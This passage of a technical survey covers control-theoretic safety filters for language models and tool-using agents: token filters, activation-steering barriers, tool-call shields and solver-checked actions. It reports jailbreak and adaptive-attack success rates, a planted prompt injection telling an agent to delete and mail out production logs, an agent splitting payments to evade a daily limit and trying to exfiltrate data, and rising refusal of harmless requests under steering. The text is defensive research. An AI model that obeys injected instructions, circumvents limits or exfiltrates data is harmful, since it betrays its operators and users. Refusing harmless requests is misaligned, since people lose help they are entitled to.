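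For γ up to 0.8, the filter added less than 0.03 seconds to the 0.11 seconds needed to generate each token. A separate language model graded the texts for naturalness and positiveness. Naturalness fell from 0.375 to between 0.327 and 0.364, while positiveness rose from 0.242 to between 0.350 and 0.385. The filter is designed to keep every text positive by the classifier's measure, but the improvement in the separate model's scores was smaller than that guarantee might suggest. With γ = 1, positiveness reached 0.660, but each token took 0.55 seconds and one text ended in a string of hashtags.

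Unlike the car, which could always brake, the filter may find no token that keeps the sentiment score high enough. With γ = 1, it rejected about 10,500 tokens per text while looking for enough that passed. The program could always stop writing, since a finished text keeps its score, but that would be like keeping a robot safe by never letting it move.

The classifier was also trained on whole texts, but the filter applies it to fragments such as "It is a". Miyaoka and Inoue acknowledge that this may make it less accurate. The filter may also reject "You are clumsy" when the sentence was about to turn into a compliment. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore built a version that evaluates three tokens at a time. With two candidate continuations per step, all of its texts were positive, compared with 70% for a method that simply takes the better candidate. With five candidates, all texts from both methods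 were positive. *RBCBF*, a later method, revises earlier parts of the text, because token-by-token signals give weak guidance when a prompt repeatedly leads the model towards the same unsafe response.

### Steering activations with a barrier

Running a classifier on every candidate token is slow. Tran, Verma and colleagues' BarrierSteer method (*Barrier Steering*, 2026) instead learns a barrier function on the model's activations.

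To get training data, they attacked each language model with nine kinds of *jailbreak*, prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The prompts covered 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, whose classifier labelled each response safe or unsafe. They gave every token the label of its response, which produced about 2.75 million examples per model. A harmless opening word thus counts as unsafe if the response later becomes harmful. They then trained small networks to output a value b that is positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones.

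During generation, BarrierSteer leaves the activations alone while b is non-negative. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that satisfies

∇b · u ≥ −αb,

where u is the change in the activations since the previous token and ∇b is the gradient of b. If b = −2 and α = 1, b must rise at a rate of 2 per token, roughly enough to bring it back to zero in one step. With α = 0.01, the required rate is only 0.02. A larger α therefore means a stronger correction here, whereas the car's filter was more cautious with a smaller one, because the car's margin was positive.

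BarrierSteer calculates the correction directly from a formula, so correcting a token takes only 2.4 milliseconds on a small model. SaP, an earlier method that runs an optimiser for each correction, takes 191 milliseconds. The table compares four models with and without BarrierSteer at α = 0.01.

| Model | Success of the nine jailbreaks | Success of an adaptive attack | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
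|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The nine jailbreaks are the same kinds used to produce the training data, although the harmful requests in the test were new. The adaptive attack is a harder test because it was not used in training and searches for prompts that work against the defended model. It still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma, and its success rate varied widely between training runs.

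Qwen's score on a general-knowledge test barely changed, but its maths score fell by almost half. The strength of the correction doesn't seem to be the cause, since the loss was just as large with α = 0.001, and three other steering methods produced similar losses. Increasing α to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate on Qwen from 25% to 3%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless requests and its general-knowledge score fell from 56% to 38%.

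Designers can also train separate barriers and combine them. Tran and colleagues trained one for each of 14 kinds of risk, such as fraud or violence, and merged them with a smooth approximation of their minimum. On Qwen, a single barrier reduced the rate of harmful responses from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%.

For a state outside the learned safe set, the theorem guarantees that each correction multiplies the violation by at most e^(−α). With α = 0.01, the guaranteed reduction is only about 1% per token, so the violation could take about 69 tokens to halve. The proof assumes that the activations move smoothly and that the difference between two successive tokens' activations approximates this motion well over one step. The theorem therefore explains little of the drop in jailbreak success, which is mainly an experimental result.

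*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering a model's activations towards an unrelated trait can also weaken its refusals of harmful requests.

### Predicting an offensive continuation

BarrierSteer reacts once the current activations look unsafe. Karnik and Bansal's method, BRT-Align, uses reachability to look further ahead. Its margin is 0.5 minus the probability that the text so far is offensive, as estimated by a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. The value V is the lowest margin between now and the end of the response. If V is zero or less, the method predicts that the response will become offensive.

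In the car example, V was calculated assuming the best possible braking, but here it is calculated assuming that nobody intervenes. By this measure, a car on cruise control heading for a wall is unsafe even a kilometre away, because it will crash if nobody brakes. Karnik and Bansal call their filter least restrictive because it changes only the responses that count as unsafe by this measure, but it can intervene before the last moment at which a correction would still work.

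Computing V on a grid is infeasible for activations with thousands of variables, so a neural network learns V from recorded responses. When V falls to a chosen threshold, the filter tries random changes of limited size to the activations and applies the one that gives the highest V.

The tests covered five open models, with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, and three sets of prompts. On average, the warning came 7 to 10 tokens before the offensive text. For Llama2-7B, the monitor caught 98% of offensive responses but also flagged 25% of acceptable ones. On one of the prompt sets, about 14% of that model's responses were offensive, and at that rate roughly three in five warnings would be false alarms. False alarms matter less if a warning triggers a mild correction than if it stops the response.

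Steering made between 54% (Falcon-7B) and 85% (Qwen2-1.5B) of otherwise offensive responses acceptable. Across all prompts, the rate of offensive responses fell from 8.0% to 3.2% for Qwen2-1.5B, but only from 1.9% to 1.7% for gpt-oss-20b, although steering had corrected 67% of that model's offensive responses in the first test. The figures for all prompts come from a single training run, but the gap between the two gpt-oss-20b results is large enough to suggest that steering also made some acceptable responses offensive.

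Responses took 0.8 to 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.6 to 2.7 for SaP. These are total times, so they don't show how much delay the steering adds. Steering had little effect on how closely responses matched their prompts overall, but individual corrections could be strange. In one example, Llama2-7B was about to continue a question about the reader's feelings with a description of sexual violence. After steering, the question was how the reader would feel in the shoes of a snowstorm.

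### Keeping a distance from the threshold

Another line of work treats the network's layers as steps in time. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep learning from a control vantage point* that each layer of a residual network adds a change to its input, much as a numerical method solves a differential equation in small steps. A network with many layers therefore resembles continuous motion, and barrier functions apply to it.

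Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, use this to study transformers. They add one token before the prompt, and a controller steers it as it passes through the layers. They prove that steering this token alone can keep the last token's toxicity score below a threshold if the score is smooth and there is always a direction in which it changes. The first token affects the last only through attention, which lets tokens influence one another. The controller therefore affects the score only indirectly, as the brakes affect the car's distance, so the proof needs a condition on the second derivative.

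Such a filter allows the score to come arbitrarily close to the threshold, where a small error could push it over. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a minimum clearance ε. Let h be the threshold minus the toxicity score. They define a *barrier Lyapunov function*,

V(h) = log(h/(h − ε)),

which grows without limit as h approaches ε. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.4 at h = 0.3 and 2.4 at h = 0.11. The filter then requires

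dV/dt ≤ −β(V(h) − V(h_c)),

where h_c is a target clearance larger than ε and β sets the speed of recovery. Below the target, V has to fall, so the clearance has to grow. Above it, the score may drift closer to the threshold. They prove that h never falls below the target or its starting value, whichever is smaller.

The proof holds only under demanding conditions. The score must be twice differentiable, which rules out classifiers built from ReLUs unless the ReLUs are replaced with a smooth function. The first token must be able to push the last one in any direction. Almost every choice of attention weights allows this in any given state, but engineers would have to check it for their own model throughout the region they want to certify. That region cannot include the least toxic states, because the score must have a non-zero slope throughout it and the slope is zero at a minimum. The controller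 must act continuously, with no limit on the size of its corrections, and the system must not initially approach the threshold too quickly.

Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated transformer with two tokens and one attention head, in which each token is a point on a circle. The toxicity score depends only on the angle between the second token and a fixed safe direction. The threshold is at 60 degrees, the minimum clearance at about 53 and the target at about 37. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold was h = 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the earlier barrier filter. No run crossed the threshold, but 1.3% came closer to it than the minimum clearance allows, probably because the program acted at intervals instead of continuously.

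The extra clearance took about 56 times as much control effort, but it helped when the researchers added an adversarial disturbance to the control. At a disturbance of 0.1, the score crossed the threshold in 18% of runs with the new filter and 55% with the old one. At 0.2, it crossed in 65% of runs with the new filter and 78% with the old one. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed language models.

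### The gap between the score and the harm

CBF-LLM has the strongest of these guarantees. Its equation of motion is exact, and the filter removes every failing token before the program selects one, so the guarantee holds even when the selection is random. But CBF-LLM guarantees only that a classifier's score stays non-negative, so the filter will pass a cruel remark if the classifier rates it as positive.

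Suppose 10% of a model's responses are harmful and a classifier misses one harmful response in 20, with no false alarms. If a filter rejects every flagged response and generates a new one, the classifier will rate every output as harmless, but about one in 180 will still be harmful. Steering could do worse, because it searches for activations that improve the classifier's score and may find some that the classifier misjudges. The error rate measured on ordinary text would then be too low for steered text.

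The experiments reveal little about these errors because the score that guides the steering is closely related to the one that measures success. Karnik and Bansal judge the corrected responses with the same offensiveness classifier that defines their margin. Tran and colleagues use the HarmBench classifier both to label their training data and to grade the results. If either classifier misses a type of harm, the filter won't learn to prevent it and the test won't detect it.

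Both teams also used *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely token, whereas many real systems pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) studied four models that gave no harmful responses to 100 test requests under greedy decoding. They built a tree of each model's likely continuations, had a language-model judge label them, and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. The total was 0.4% for two Qwen models and 21% for Mistral-7B. These models were not steered, but the result shows how much a test with greedy decoding can miss.

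The researchers mostly acknowledge the gap. Tran and colleagues say that their guarantee covers activations, not the generated text, and depends on the barriers capturing the intended property. They argue that more flexible barriers can narrow the gap. In the test with 14 kinds of risk, the rate of harmful responses was 2.9% with linear barriers and 0.9% with neural networks. Karnik and Bansal say that their method works with any classifier, but they want it tested on other harms and against attackers who adapt to it.

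Miyaoka and Inoue consider the problem about as hard as designing the reward model used to train language models from human feedback. They argue that a filter is easier to fix, because operators can switch it off or replace a flawed score without retraining the language model. This is a good practical reason to use a filter, but it doesn't strengthen the original guarantee.

A clearance margin is a more mathematical answer. If a filter keeps one score at least 0.1 below the threshold, and a second score never differs from the first by more than 0.04, the second stays at least 0.06 below the threshold. Singh and colleagues use this argument to cover the difference between a classifier and its smooth substitute. It would also cover the difference between a classifier and real harm if that difference had a known limit, but nobody has established one. Checking a text claim by claim, as *C-SafeGen*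 (2026) does, leaves the same problem, because a learned model still evaluates each claim. The problem is smaller when the constraint concerns an action that ordinary software can recognise, such as a command to delete a file.

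## Filtering the actions of language-model agents

A language-model *agent* acts by writing *tool calls*, structured requests that each name an operation and its details. Another program carries out each call, and the agent reads the result before writing the next one. Because the agent has to request a file deletion in this form, ordinary software can recognise the command. A filter can sit between the agent and the program that carries out its calls, just as a safety filter sits between a controller and a car's brakes.

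Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that the safety guarantee belongs at the tool-call interface rather than in the model. Operators replace a language model every few months, and a proof about the old model then no longer applies. The file system or payment service behind the interface changes less often, and it is where deleting a database or wiring a payment becomes irreversible. Such a filter covers only harm done through tool calls, so it would not stop an agent from misleading its user in a chat reply.

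### Describing the state with a few facts

The natural choice of state for an agent is its whole transcript, which grows with every call. Baheri and Wei replace it with a short list of true-or-false facts that an engineer chooses for the application, such as whether the agent has permission to write files, whether it is in a protected directory, and whether it has already made an irreversible call. Four facts give at most 16 abstract states. The actions are types of tool call. If deleting a file is harmless in one directory and disastrous in another, the action type or the facts must record the directory.

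One action, HALT, ends the task and hands control to a human. The shield permits it in every abstract state.

The method makes four assumptions:

- The abstract states have the Markov property, so the rest of the transcript has no bearing on what happens next.
- Harm is permanent, so an unsafe state stays unsafe.
- HALT always leads to a safe state.
- The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever controller chose it.

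HALT makes software easier to protect than a car, because a car keeps moving when its controller stops, while files stay as they are when nobody touches them. An agent that has done no harm yet can therefore usually stop without doing any. But it can't safely stop after shutting down an old server and before starting the new one.

The last assumption is reasonable for a file system, which deletes a file the same way whichever model issues the command. It is more doubtful when the environment includes a person who approves requests, because a more persuasive model may get approval more often than the model that produced the data.

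### Estimating the risk from logs

The aim is to limit the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of calls, T. Calculating this limit requires the probability of each outcome of each action, which nobody knows. Baheri and Wei estimate these probabilities from logs of earlier runs and put a confidence set around each estimate. The engineer must list every possible outcome of each call, but doesn't need to know how likely each one is. The guarantee no longer holds if the list omits a possible outcome, whereas extra outcomes only make the result more cautious.

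For an action with k possible outcomes and n logged samples, the radius of the confidence set is

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2)R/δ ) ),

where R is the number of state-action pairs and δ is the permitted chance that any of the R sets misses the true probabilities. With 4,000 samples, two outcomes, 96 pairs and δ = 0.05, this gives

β = √( (2/4000) · ln(2 × 96/0.05) ) ≈ 0.064.

The radius limits the sum of the errors in all the probabilities, so with two outcomes, each probability can be wrong by at most half the radius, or 0.032. If a call misfired in 12% of the logged cases, its true misfire rate lies between 8.8% and 15.2%.

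The logging agent's choices depended on earlier events, so the number of times it tried an action is not independent of the results. Baheri and Wei therefore fix n for each pair before looking at the logs, use exactly the first n samples and discard the rest. If a pair has fewer than n samples, its confidence set contains every possible combination of probabilities.

### A bound for every controller

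The calculation then works backwards from the end of the task, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Let Vₖ(s) be an upper bound on the probability of harm within the next k calls, starting from state s. It is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after HALT. In the other states V₀ is 0, and

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted a of max over q in C(s, a) of Σ q(s′)Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where C(s, a) is the confidence set and q is a set of probabilities from it. Unlike reachability, the calculation assumes the worst permitted action as well as the worst probabilities that the logs allow.

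The bound holds for every controller behind the shield because none can do worse than taking the worst permitted action at every step. This is true even if a language model uses its whole transcript to choose an action, or chooses at random. With probability at least 1 − δ over the collection of the logs, every controller that respects the shield has a risk of at most V_T, evaluated at the starting state. Operators can switch to a new language model without repeating the calculation, provided the environment, permissions, facts and definition of harm stay the same.

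Worst-case reasoning can require a lot of data. If an action has done no harm in 4,000 logged uses but harm is listed as a possible outcome, the calculation must still allow for a 3.2% risk of harm per use. If the agent can use the action ten times, the bound on the total risk is 1 − 0.968¹⁰, or about 28%. Reducing that bound to 5% would take nearly 160,000 samples, because the per-use allowance shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. The method works best when only a few actions might lead to harm and the task doesn't need them, so the shield can forbid them.

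A shield that permits only HALT is always safe, so the difficulty is to keep the shield safe while forbidding as little as possible. The program that builds the shield starts by permitting every action. If the risk is above the budget, it removes one action from one state and recalculates. It gives priority to removals that reduce the risk most, affect actions a competent agent would rarely use, and keep the goal reachable. Baheri and Wei do not claim that the resulting shield is the least restrictive possible.

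### Tests on a grid and in a file system

Baheri and Wei could compare the bound with the true risk on a small grid. An agent crosses the seven-by-seven grid from one corner to the opposite one within 16 moves, and the nine cells in the middle are unsafe. Its moves slip 16% of the time. Without a shield, the worst controller reaches an unsafe cell almost every time.

A shield built from 12,000 logged runs, with a risk budget of 10%, had a certified risk of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. An adversary playing the worst permitted moves reached the unsafe cells in 1.0% of 40,000 runs. The researchers then drew 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes and built a shield from each set. Every shield's true risk was below both its certified risk and the budget. However, the shield was stricter than necessary. It forbade 50.5% of state-action pairs, but would have forbidden 25.5% if the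 program could have used the discarded samples.

The file-system test is closer to the intended use. The agent has to get confirmation and then write to a protected production directory. It can cause harm by giving itself access to production before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. Baheri and Wei built five shields from the logs of 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that never did either, and tested each shield against an adversary.

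| Shield | State-action pairs forbidden | Adversary causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case over the confidence sets | 4.2% | Never |
| Bayesian estimate of the probabilities | 8.3% | Never |
| Forbids any pair seen fewer than ten times | 80.2% | Never |
| Treats the estimated probabilities as exact | 0% | Always |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0% | Always |

The last two had a certified risk of zero because no harm appeared in the logs. Baheri and Wei's shield instead uses worst-case assumptions for untried actions, but it forbids one only if harm could follow. That removed about four of the 96 pairs. The scripted agent completed 99% of its tasks behind every shield. It did so even behind the one that forbade 80.2% of pairs, because that shield allowed whatever the agent did often. An agent that worked differently would probably complete fewer tasks behind it.

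### Seven controllers behind one shield

The same shield, without further adjustment, then filtered the actions of seven controllers. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were three small open language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each tested with both greedy decoding and random sampling. Each controller attempted the task 150 times. In 39 of these runs, the first file that the agent read contained a *prompt injection*, a planted instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. The shield blocked forbidden calls and let the model try again, but selected HALT after four blocked calls in a row.

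| Controller | Unsafe runs, without → with shield | Successful runs, without → with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% → 0% | 99.3% → 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, greedy | 70.7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 3 billion parameters, greedy | 78.7% → 0% | 3.3% → 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, greedy | 20.7% → 0% | 55.3% → 55.3% |

No controller caused harm in any of the 1,050 shielded runs. With 95% confidence, this puts the average rate of harm below 0.29% and the rate for any single controller below 2%. Baheri and Wei designed both the sandbox and the shield, so the result checks the method more than it provides evidence about real file systems, where choosing the right facts is harder.

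The largest model was dangerous only when attacked. Without the shield, the injection succeeded in 31 of the model's 39 attacked runs. The shield blocked 39 injected deletions and nothing else, and the model's success rate did not change.

The shield raised the middle model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%. This model tended to give itself access to production before asking for confirmation. When the shield blocked that call, the model often then got the confirmation. A filter that stopped the task at the first forbidden call would have been just as safe but would have prevented this recovery. With greedy decoding, the smallest model always began with the same forbidden call and halted safely without completing the task.

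### Testing whether the facts are enough

The guarantee depends on the Markov assumption. This assumption fails if, for example, the engineer forgets to record whether the agent has confirmation. The abstract state is then the same before and after the agent gets confirmation, but the consequences of writing to production differ because they depend on information that only the earlier transcript contains.

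Baheri and Wei test for this by collecting all the logged cases with the same state and action, grouping them by the previous state, and checking whether the next states occur at different rates in different groups. In the file system, the test found no difference in any of the 15 state-action pairs with enough data. When they deleted the confirmation fact, it found a difference in four of the seven testable pairs.

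The test can therefore refute a set of facts but never certify one. It detects only dependence that shows up in the previous abstract state. If an agent creates a shortcut from a harmless directory to a protected one and uses it five calls later, the previous state may not record the shortcut. Testing longer histories needs much more data. On the grid, the test could examine 160 pairs when it used the previous state, but none when it also used the previous action. Engineers who revise the facts after a failed test also need new logs for the certificate, because the proof doesn't cover facts chosen from the same data.

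A second theorem bounds the added risk from a small violation. If the history can change the outcome probabilities by at most η in total, the certified risk over T calls rises by at most Tη/2. For ten calls, an η of 0.01 could add five percentage points, which was the whole risk budget in the file-system test. The logs from that test were not enough to show that η was that small. The largest difference measured was 0.08, and chance alone could have produced a difference of 0.20.

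### Rules written by hand

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) takes a simpler approach, in which users write rules with a trigger, a check and a response, and no probabilities or future risks are calculated. For example, a rule might be triggered by any transfer of money, check whether the recipient is a verified family member, and ask the user to confirm if not. A $100 payment to the user's son Bob would then go through without interruption, but a payment to a new colleague called Bob would need confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or ask the language model to reconsider, though this last response gives the decision back to the component that the rule is supposed to guard against.

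The researchers tested the rules on three kinds of agent. They gave one, which writes and runs code, 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The rules flagged nothing in two categories, where the programs turned out not to contain the fault being checked for. In the other 23, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers later judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. The rules caught only three of the 25 programs in the category for side channels, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through timing.

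In tests on a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task, but the robot completed slightly fewer safe tasks. One rule lets the robot pour water only onto objects on an approved list, which includes houseplants but not laptops. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every violation of traffic law.

Writing rules by hand takes work, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. When its rules for the household robot flagged a task as hazardous, they were correct about 96% of the time, but they missed 29% of the hazardous tasks. Its rules for the driving test prevented violations in only five of the eight scenarios.

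These rules are easier to write and read than a probabilistic certificate, and they add only milliseconds of delay. But a rule fails when its check misses a case. For example, a check that looks for the usual command for deleting files will miss a program that overwrites them instead. There is also no proof that a set of rules prevents a harmful outcome over a whole task, because a sequence of calls can do harm even if no single call triggers a rule.

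### Checking actions with a logic solver

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on long sequences of actions. In the proposed design, called *executable proof-constrained action*, the agent must express each action in a fixed format with typed fields, and the filter rejects anything else. A small program translates the fields into logical formulas without using a language model. A solver then checks whether the action is consistent with the current state and a list of rules that the agent cannot change. If it is not, the filter blocks the action.

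In their example, an agent may send at most 500 a day and tries to get around the limit by sending 200 three times. A filter that checked each transfer alone would allow all three, but the state here includes the total sent so far, so the third transfer would break the limit by bringing the total to 600. The agent may instead try to raise the limit, but a second rule allows this only for agents with a privilege level of at least ten, and this agent's level is one.

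The proof has the same form as the one for Simplex, but the filter needs no fallback controller, because a bank balance doesn't change when the filter refuses a command, whereas a car keeps moving. The proof assumes that each action has exactly one result. If a call can go wrong, the filter would have to check that every possible result obeys the rules, not just the intended one.

In repeated trials of the transfer task with five language models, the filter blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate sequence. A language model used as the judge was unreliable, with accuracy between 43% and 100%. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision and the judge about 15 seconds, although the first figure covers only the solver. Access control without memory scored 50% with four of the five models. A plain program that kept a running total would also have stopped the split transfers, so the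 results are stronger evidence for remembering past actions than for using a solver.

In a second test, an agent tried to steal confidential data. Once the agent has read the data, the filter marks the session, and a marked session can't connect to the public internet. Over 12 rounds, the agent found a permitted way to read the database but no way to send the data out, and it eventually stopped trying.

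Wu and colleagues acknowledge two main weaknesses. The proof covers only the listed rules, so somebody has to think of every necessary one. The typed action must also match what the system does. If an action labelled "send report" also attaches the customer database, the solver's proof will be valid but will apply to the wrong action. They think the method suits a limited number of non-negotiable rules better than broad business policies.

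Baheri and Wei's shield also depends on a good description, but it allows for uncertain outcomes and gives a probabilistic guarantee. When the outcome of each action is known and the rules are exact, the logical check gives a stronger guarantee. Neither result shows which kinds of requirement a gate can enforce.

### Language models above a robot's control loop

Robots keep moving when a filter refuses a command, and they need control signals much faster than a language model can produce them. Du and Chan (2026) find in *Large Language Models in the Loop* that most designs therefore use the language model as a slow supervisor, which chooses settings such as a target speed, a route or a limit every few seconds or minutes. A conventional controller with its own proof sends control signals many times a second to follow those settings. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps the previous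 settings.

The stability argument treats the model's mistakes as a disturbance. Suppose a robot's controller sets its acceleration to 2(r − v), where v is the speed and r the target chosen by the language model. The ideal target is 1 m/s, and the model's choice is never more than 0.3 m/s away from it. Then

|v(t) − 1| ≤ |v(0) − 1|e^(−2t) + 0.3.

The initial error fades, and the speed ends up within 0.3 m/s of the ideal. A system with this kind of bound is *input-to-state stable*, which means a limited disturbance causes only a limited error in the long run.

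Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, because nobody has a general bound on a language model's errors. A model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, so its probabilities don't provide such a bound. They also consider a bound that holds only with a certain probability, but that guarantee weakens over time. If the errors in 1% of the model's settings exceed the bound and the model chooses a new setting every ten seconds, the chance that it stays within the bound for an hour is under 3%, assuming the errors are independent.

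An engineer can impose a bound by rejecting any target speed outside, say, 0 to 2 m/s. This keeps the speed within 1 m/s of the ideal, but that bound may be too loose to be useful. For a choice such as which bottle to pick up, there may be no meaningful distance between the right answer and a wrong one.

Switching between settings can make a system unstable even if each setting is stable on its own. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) distinguishes five levels of authority that an AI agent can have over a control system. At the lowest level, the agent runs a fixed controller. At higher levels, it can adjust the controller's parameters, choose between controllers, rearrange the components, and finally change the goal. Each level adds new ways for the system to become unstable, and their effects can combine.

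The standard way to keep a system stable when an agent switches between controllers is to require a minimum average time between switches. Suppose each controller has a Lyapunov function that decays exponentially at a rate of 0.5 per second, but a switch can multiply the value by up to four because the new controller has a different function. The value takes ln 4/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds, to shrink by a factor of four, so the system still converges if the average time between switches is longer than that. Eslami and Yu look for conditions that also cover changing parameters and delays.

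*Physical AI* (2026) points out that a stable robot may still hit an obstacle on its way to the goal. Many designs therefore add a safety filter below the language model. *From Words to Safety* (2025) derives constraints from instructions in ordinary language, and a filter enforces them while the robot moves. If an instruction is mistranslated, the filter enforces the wrong constraint. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) adds a check that can reject an unsafe instruction before the robot acts on it, followed by checks on the plan.

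In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) prove that no command can bypass their gate if the robot accepts commands only through it. But in 1,000 simulated trials, the gate stopped only 96.2% of unauthorised actions, so it must have approved the rest. Their system also monitors actions after approval, since conditions can change while a robot is moving. It detected 61.3% of the violations that arose during execution, and reduced the share of such cases in which unsafe actions continued from 100% to 22.2%. These figures are weak evidence about real robots, because the simulated monitor was set to detect an average of 60% of violations at each check.

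## Proposals to extend control theory to general-purpose AI

Safeguards such as a tool-call shield for one file system or a robot's collision filter each cover a single application. General-purpose AI systems write code, give advice and run equipment, so a safety case for one application covers little of what they do. Several researchers have proposed broader frameworks, which differ in what they treat as the plant (the system being controlled). The plant may be the AI model itself, the model together with its user, or everything the model can affect.

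### A stack of ten layers

In *Out of Control*, Elija Perrier argues that research on *alignment*, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, has two gaps. Much of it consists of observations about particular models, without formal results that would let researchers compare methods or predict how they generalise. Researchers also lack a shared account of where in an AI system each method acts, so they can't easily tell how two methods will interact.

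Perrier's *alignment control stack* has ten layers: physical infrastructure, system software, the AI framework, model architecture, training, behavioural output, interpretability, safety and alignment, interactions between AI systems, and society. Each layer has its own state, measurements and possible controls. For example, a token filter acts on behavioural output, but poor data in the training layer just below can undermine it.

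A toy example connects training to behaviour. Let w be the model's weights, u the update that training applies to them, and y a safety score such as toxicity. Then

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + ξₜ and yₜ = c·wₜ + vₜ,

where c is a known vector, ξ is noise from training on random batches and v is noise in the score. Both kinds of noise are Gaussian. The controller tries to keep y near a target without making large updates, so it minimises the expected sum of the squared deviations and squared updates. Control theorists can solve this *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* problem exactly. A *Kalman filter* estimates the weights from the noisy scores, and a feedback rule turns the estimate into an update. Engineers can design the two separately, and the combination is still optimal.

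Suppose there is a single weight, c = 1, both noises have a variance of 1, and deviations and updates carry equal penalties. The filter and the feedback rule then both use the factor 0.618. If the predicted score is 5 above the target and the measured score is 7 above, the new estimate is 5 + 0.618 × 2, or about 6.2 above the target. The controller subtracts 0.618 times this estimate, or about 3.9. If the variance of the measurement noise were 10, the estimate would move only 27% of the way from the prediction to the measurement.

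The linear-Gaussian assumption removes most of the real difficulty. A language model's toxicity is not a fixed weighted sum of its weights. The example also assumes that c is known and the weights are hidden, whereas developers can read a real model's weights but don't know how they produce behaviour. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so no controller could be certain of keeping the score below a threshold. The squared cost also penalises a score that is too low as much as one that is too high. The solution therefore minimises the average cost but doesn't enforce a constraint.

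The filter's formula in the example also assumes a steady state, which does not exist if independent noise affects two or more weights. A single score measures only one combination of the weights, so training noise makes the uncertainty about other combinations grow with every update. Perrier calls the example a toy model and does not test the framework on a real AI system.

### Treating the user as part of the plant

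The harm a chatbot does usually depends on what its user does next. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a child who asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. Telling the child to pour the kernels into a bowl does no immediate harm, but the child may choose a metal bowl and later put it in the microwave. The chatbot is then like the car 30 metres from the wall, which has not yet broken any rule.

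The full state includes the world, the user's beliefs and intentions, and the AI system's internal state z, such as an encoding of the conversation. Only z is available to the AI system, so the calculation uses z alone. Let ℓ(z) be a margin that is negative when the AI system assesses that the user may have come to serious harm. The value function is

V(z) = max over a of min over b in B(z) of min{ ℓ(z), E[V(z′)] },

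where a is the AI system's action, b is the user's response, B(z) is the set of responses the designer allows for, and E averages over what the AI system might observe next. This is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with the user in place of the disturbance. The filter passes a reply if a fallback policy could still prevent harm afterwards, whichever responses in B(z) the user chooses. In the example, it would change "a bowl" to "a microwave-safe bowl".

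The guarantee depends on which human responses B(z) includes. If it includes everything a person could do, no reply is safe, because the child might microwave metal whatever the chatbot writes. If it leaves out ignoring a clear warning, the revised reply counts as safe, but the guarantee doesn't cover a child who ignores the warning. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using a language model to generate plausible human responses.

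Their theorem extends the step-by-step argument for Simplex to show that an interaction that starts safe stays safe, whatever the main policy proposes. It assumes that the filter's predictions are accurate and that the user stays within B(z). "Safe" also means only that the AI system never judges that harm may have occurred, so the filter misses any danger that the AI system does not recognise. The value function also takes an average, so a reply that leads to a value of 3 or −1 with equal probability scores 1 and passes, although half the time it leads to a state from which the AI system cannot guarantee safety.

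Bajcsy and Fisac have proposed this filter but not built it, and they expect learned components to provide only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. Their evidence is a handful of exchanges with GPT-4. When they gave it a conversation about popcorn and asked whether the user might have been harmed, its reply mentioned that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. This suggests that a language model could help to define ℓ, but computing V over a long conversation is much harder.

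### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches in which a guarantee has three components. A *world model* describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the AI system meets the specification within that world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. As with a safety filter, the guarantee doesn't depend on how developers built the AI system.

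One of the simpler proposed examples is translating a program from C to Rust. A language model writes the translation. The world model describes the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. The specification requires the two programs to behave identically and rules out certain security flaws, and the verifier checks a proof that the translation meets it. For a self-driving car, the world model must also cover the weather, other road users and human preferences, and engineers would have to learn parts of it from data.

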